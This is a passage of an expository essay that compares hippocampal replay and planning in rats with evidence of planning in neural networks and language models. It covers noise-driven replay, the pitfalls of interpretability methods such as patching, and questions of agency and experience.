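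There is still a reasonable case for calling experience replay planning. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, define planning as using extra computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. They point out that replaying steps the program has already taken produces exactly the same updates as querying a perfect model about only those steps.

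Their argument has some force even under the narrower definition used here. A program that replays two connected experiences can assign a higher value to a route it has never taken in full, much as the rat linked the passage to the food overnight.

Van Hasselt and colleagues explain why standard experience replay cannot plan forward from the present. The program's stored experiences rarely include its exact current situation, and they record only what followed the action it took, not what would have followed other actions. Prospective replay in the hippocampus is supposed to be evidence of planning forward from the present.

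Using the word "replay" for both brains and networks can hide differences in what the process does. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot with artificial place cells. When the robot first reaches a goal, it reactivates those cells in reverse order to build a map of how close each place is to the reward, which it later uses to choose a direction. The paper compares hippocampal replay and "preplay", which it uses to mean any path-like sequence before a movement, to Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program tries out many continuations before it moves. But the robot's replay only trains the map and doesn't try out continuations.

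### Sequences that come from noise

Some networks produce activity that resembles hippocampal replay. In *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to track a simulated animal's position from its velocity. The networks contained random noise, so they also had to correct the errors it caused. The task involved no reward, goal or choice of route. When the researchers removed the velocity signal and left only the noise, the decoded position still moved smoothly around the arena, much as it had during tracking.

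The mathematics explains why. Without input, the activity of an ideal network of this kind changes at each small time step by

Δr = σ² ∇log p(r) Δt + √2 σ η

Here r is the network's activity, p(r) is how likely that activity is during tracking, and ∇log p(r) points towards more likely activity. σ sets the noise strength, η is a random number for each unit, and Δt is the step length. The √2 appears because the researchers doubled the noise variance when they removed the input.

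The first term is the network's correction for noise, which keeps its activity close to patterns that represent real positions. The second term is the noise, which shifts the activity from one represented position to another. Similarly, when someone shakes a grooved tray with a marble in it, the marble moves along the groove, but its path doesn't depend on a destination.

Activity in these networks can even look like a preference for certain places. When Krishna and colleagues trained them on the movements of an animal that mostly stayed in a ring in the middle of the arena, the noise-driven paths stayed in the ring too.

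In *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026) made network replay more closely resemble brain replay by adding negative feedback, which stops the activity from settling in one place, and momentum, which speeds it up. In networks trained on T-maze runs, some of the resulting paths visited more than one endpoint. An experimenter who decoded these paths might think the network was comparing the arms.

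With momentum, the paths took up to 30% less time than the original runs. This is far less than the roughly twentyfold compression in rats, but Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues note that estimates for animals range from almost none to twentyfold, depending on the method.

A network can have place-like units without producing replay. *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* reports that such units appeared in all of its networks, which were trained to predict what an animal would sense. Replay appeared only in the networks that had recurrent connections, received head-direction information and predicted several steps at once. These networks had formed a map of the arena's geometry, and a simulated head-direction signal could steer their replay.

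Replay in a network is therefore decent evidence that the network has a map, which planning requires. Another circuit could use the replayed paths to plan, but the paths alone do not show that one does. The same is true of the ready-made sequences that might underlie preplay.

Krishna and colleagues similarly conclude that replay in brains could be a by-product of learning to cope with noise, even if the brain also uses it for something. But noise does not easily explain the best evidence from rats. Krishna and colleagues' theory predicts that activity during rest will represent places about as often as the animal visited them. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats spent more time at some other wells than at Home, yet replay favoured Home, and the bias shifted when the experimenters moved Home. A network that only tracks position has no goal that experimenters could move. Of the standards that decoding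 alone can meet, "changes with the goal" is therefore the most useful for telling planning from noise.

### Who chooses the label

Experimenters can check whether a place cell represents the north-east corner by using video to see where the rat was when the cell fired. Researchers often label a feature in a language model from the text that activates it or the words it makes more likely, which leaves more room for interpretation.

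*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes this choice explicit. It uses the model's final step, which turns activity into a score for every token, to rank tokens by how strongly a feature promotes them. The feature counts as encoding a word if the word ranks near the top and the model later writes it.

If a feature's top tokens are "rabbit", "hare", "fur" and "burrow", and the line ends in "rabbit", the feature counts as encoding "rabbit". It would have counted as encoding "burrow" if the line had ended in that word instead. The paper therefore adds a causal test, in which subtracting the feature from the model's activity has to change the later word.

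The problem is worse when researchers match a whole network to an algorithm. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough mapping can align any network with any algorithm. For example, someone could label the first four hours on a clock "passage", "courtyard", "gate" and "food", and the clock would then appear to trace a route to food. To avoid this, researchers need to keep the mapping simple, fix it in advance and test it on new cases.

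Even a correct label may identify only a goal. Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier work on planning in language models looked for a representation of a goal but not for reasoning towards it.

The contrast with place cells is only partial. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could check the positions they decoded from their foraging agents against the true ones, because the simulation recorded every step. They trained their decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. However, in some experiments they had trained the agents to report their own position, so the position code was partly a product of that training. Researchers also can't directly check what place cells represent during replay, because the rat is not at the place the cells represent.

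People disagree about when a decodable signal counts as a representation, even in brains. In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that a correlation an experimenter can read is not necessarily information the brain uses. The philosopher Nicholas Shea is more permissive. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he argues that an internal state represents something if the relation between them helps explain how the system performs its function. On his account, a system can acquire a function through evolution or by learning from feedback.

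On Shea's view, training could therefore give a network real representations. The routes encoded in the Sokoban network seem to qualify, since the network uses them to solve levels. The rhyme encoded at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B probably does not, since the model gets the rhyme it writes from elsewhere. Brette's objection has little force against the Sokoban routes, because when the researchers changed them, the agent's moves changed too.

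### What "before" means in a transformer

A rat can wait at a junction, but a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, has no rest period in which replay could occur. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer normally makes one pass through its layers for every token, easy or hard. "Present before the action" therefore has to mean something else for a transformer, and there are at least three options.

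While a model computes the word "an", features for "accountant" may become active in an earlier layer and influence later ones.

"Earlier" can also mean at an earlier token, which is how *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* defines planning. If a line break is token 10 and "rabbit" will be token 18, activity at the line break can count as planning "rabbit" while the model is writing token 12. The rhyming experiments also use this meaning.

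A network's activity at an early token can carry information about later ones for a reason that has little to do with planning. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small transformers on sequences that began with random tokens and then repeated whichever token had been most common. Keeping count does not help predict random tokens, but probes could read the most common token so far from the networks' activity during the random part.

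Rofin and colleagues identify two causes. The first, pre-caching, is that training rewards a network for storing information that later positions will use. The second, circuit sharing, is that a transformer uses the same connections at every position, so a calculation that is useful late in the sequence also happens early. When they blocked both during training, the probes did much worse.

Pre-caching is at least a kind of preparation, but circuit sharing can produce information about the future as a by-product. This might explain why Ma and Rui could decode an upcoming rhyme at the line break in models that did not use that information there.

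The third option is earlier text. A model that writes out its reasoning can read each step when it computes the next, so writing gives it something like a pause. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested how well two models' activity predicted their later tokens as they generated a series of random samples. Predictions were much worse for tokens further ahead, but they improved as the models' output accumulated. Eventually, the activity explained nearly 80% of the variance in a Llama model and almost all of it in a Qwen model.

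The paper interprets this as the models settling on a plan. A simpler possibility is that a long series is easier to continue predictably than a short one. Either way, researchers could reach different conclusions about the same model depending on whether they examined it at the start of its answer or halfway through.

Researchers can also train a model to pause. Noci and colleagues let a model feed its internal activity back into itself for several steps before it produced the next token, and trained each step to match one of the tokens to come. The model did substantially better at mazes and Sudoku than models without the pause. This pause is the closest counterpart to a rat waiting at a junction, but decoding future tokens from it would be weak evidence of planning, because the model was trained to match those tokens. Changing one of the steps to see whether the model takes a different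 route would be a better test.

### Unnatural states and compensation

Researchers can intervene far more precisely in a network than in a rat, but even patching, which copies activity from a normal run, can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally.

A network with two units might have natural states that all lie inside a circle of radius 1. One input produces the activities (0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.1, 0.9). Both states lie inside the circle, because the squares of each pair sum to 0.82. Patching the second unit's activity from the second input into the network's response to the first gives (0.9, 0.9). Each value occurs naturally, but their squares sum to 1.62, so the combination lies outside the circle.

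*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting like this one, patching enough combinations must produce unnatural states. It also finds that several common methods produce such states in practice.

Patching can put a network into an unnatural state that produces the expected output for the wrong reason. For example, it may switch on a dormant pathway, which carries no useful signal in normal operation. If the agent then takes the other route, researchers may wrongly conclude that the patched activity normally selects the route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that researchers disagree about how common this problem is, and that some departures from natural activity are harmless. It also describes a method that moves steered activity back towards natural states.

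Stimulating a brain carries the same risk. Basu and colleagues made orbitofrontal neurons fire regardless of which well they signalled, which probably created a pattern unlike any the rat's brain would produce by itself.

Removing activity can mislead in the opposite direction, because other components may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time from a language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss without any retraining. Animals can also compensate after brain damage, though often more slowly. Kim and Frank's rats with hippocampal lesions eventually learned the W-track, perhaps using other parts of the brain.

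A component may matter in normal operation even if removing it has no effect, because other parts may compensate. In a network, researchers can check this by holding the later layers at their usual activity while they remove the component. In a rat, they can silence a region briefly to leave less time for new learning, but they cannot hold the rest of the brain at its usual activity.

### Planning without replay

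A network without replay may still plan. A satellite navigation system has no place-cell sequences, but it uses a map to work out where possible turns lead before it recommends one. This meets the definition of planning, except that the driver carries out the chosen action.

Neural networks can also plan without replay. The spacetime attractor settles on all the steps of a route in parallel, and the Sokoban network extends several routes at once from both ends. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found signs of something similar in transformers trained to find paths. Before they produced the first step, their activity contained a fairly large amount of information about several later ones. In a task based on grammatical rules, the amount of information decreased steadily for steps further ahead. The measurements do not show that the networks used this information, but if a network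 does plan this way, a search for activity that represents one place after another could miss the plan.

A language model can also plan in writing. Given a description of a maze, it might write that the left passage ends at a wall and the right one leads to the food, so it will go right. Researchers can test whether the model relies on this text by swapping the two passages in the written reasoning and checking whether it now goes left. If it does, a lack of replay-like activity inside the model would not be evidence against planning.

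Adding a wall across the end of a planned route, as in the monkey test, would be a fairer test for both brains and networks, because it works whatever form the plan takes.

### Planning, wanting and experience

A satellite navigation system can plan a route to the airport without wanting to go there. But when activity in a thirsty rat's orbitofrontal cortex signals the next water well, few people would object to saying that the rat wants the water.

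The recording alone does not justify this. The rat needs water to live, works to get it when thirsty and loses interest after drinking enough. Its brain also shares with ours many of the circuits involved in thirst and reward. The philosopher Michael Tye argues in *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016) that if an animal behaves as we do in similar circumstances, we should prefer to explain its behaviour by similar causes unless we have a reason not to.

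People write constantly about what they want, so a language model trained on their text will do the same whether or not it wants anything. When Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before writing a line of verse, the activity indicated where the line was heading, but it was not evidence that the model cared how the line ended.

The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues are a harder case. They have simulated levels of health, food, water and energy, and they die if their health runs out. At each step an agent receives a reward of 0.5 if all four levels are above half, and the reward drops by 0.2 for each level below half. The agents learned to return to places where they had found food, much as a hungry animal would.

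On a cautious view, a foraging agent's low water is only a model of need. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argue that an agent must be a distinct individual that acts on its surroundings according to its own norms, and they look for the basis of those norms in how living things maintain themselves. A rat that does not drink will die, but when a foraging agent "dies", the program starts a new episode with the same network. The researchers also decided that low water should count as bad for the agent.

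Patrick Butlin is more permissive in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023). He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that also use a model to search ahead may be able to act for reasons. The Sokoban network looks like a reasonable candidate for acting for reasons, since it learned from reward and works out where its moves lead. On this view, evidence of planning could show that a network has a richer form of agency, but it would not show that the network has desires like a rat's.

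Evidence of planning does not settle whether a system has experiences, because the definition of planning does not require any feeling or awareness. Even in rats, the case for experience rests mostly on their similarity to humans and their responses to injury and reward, not on replay. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers thought it unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious but took the possibility seriously for their successors. One of his reasons for doubt was the models' lack of unified agency. Good evidence of planning might weaken that reason a little, but it would not affect others, such as the lack of a body and senses.
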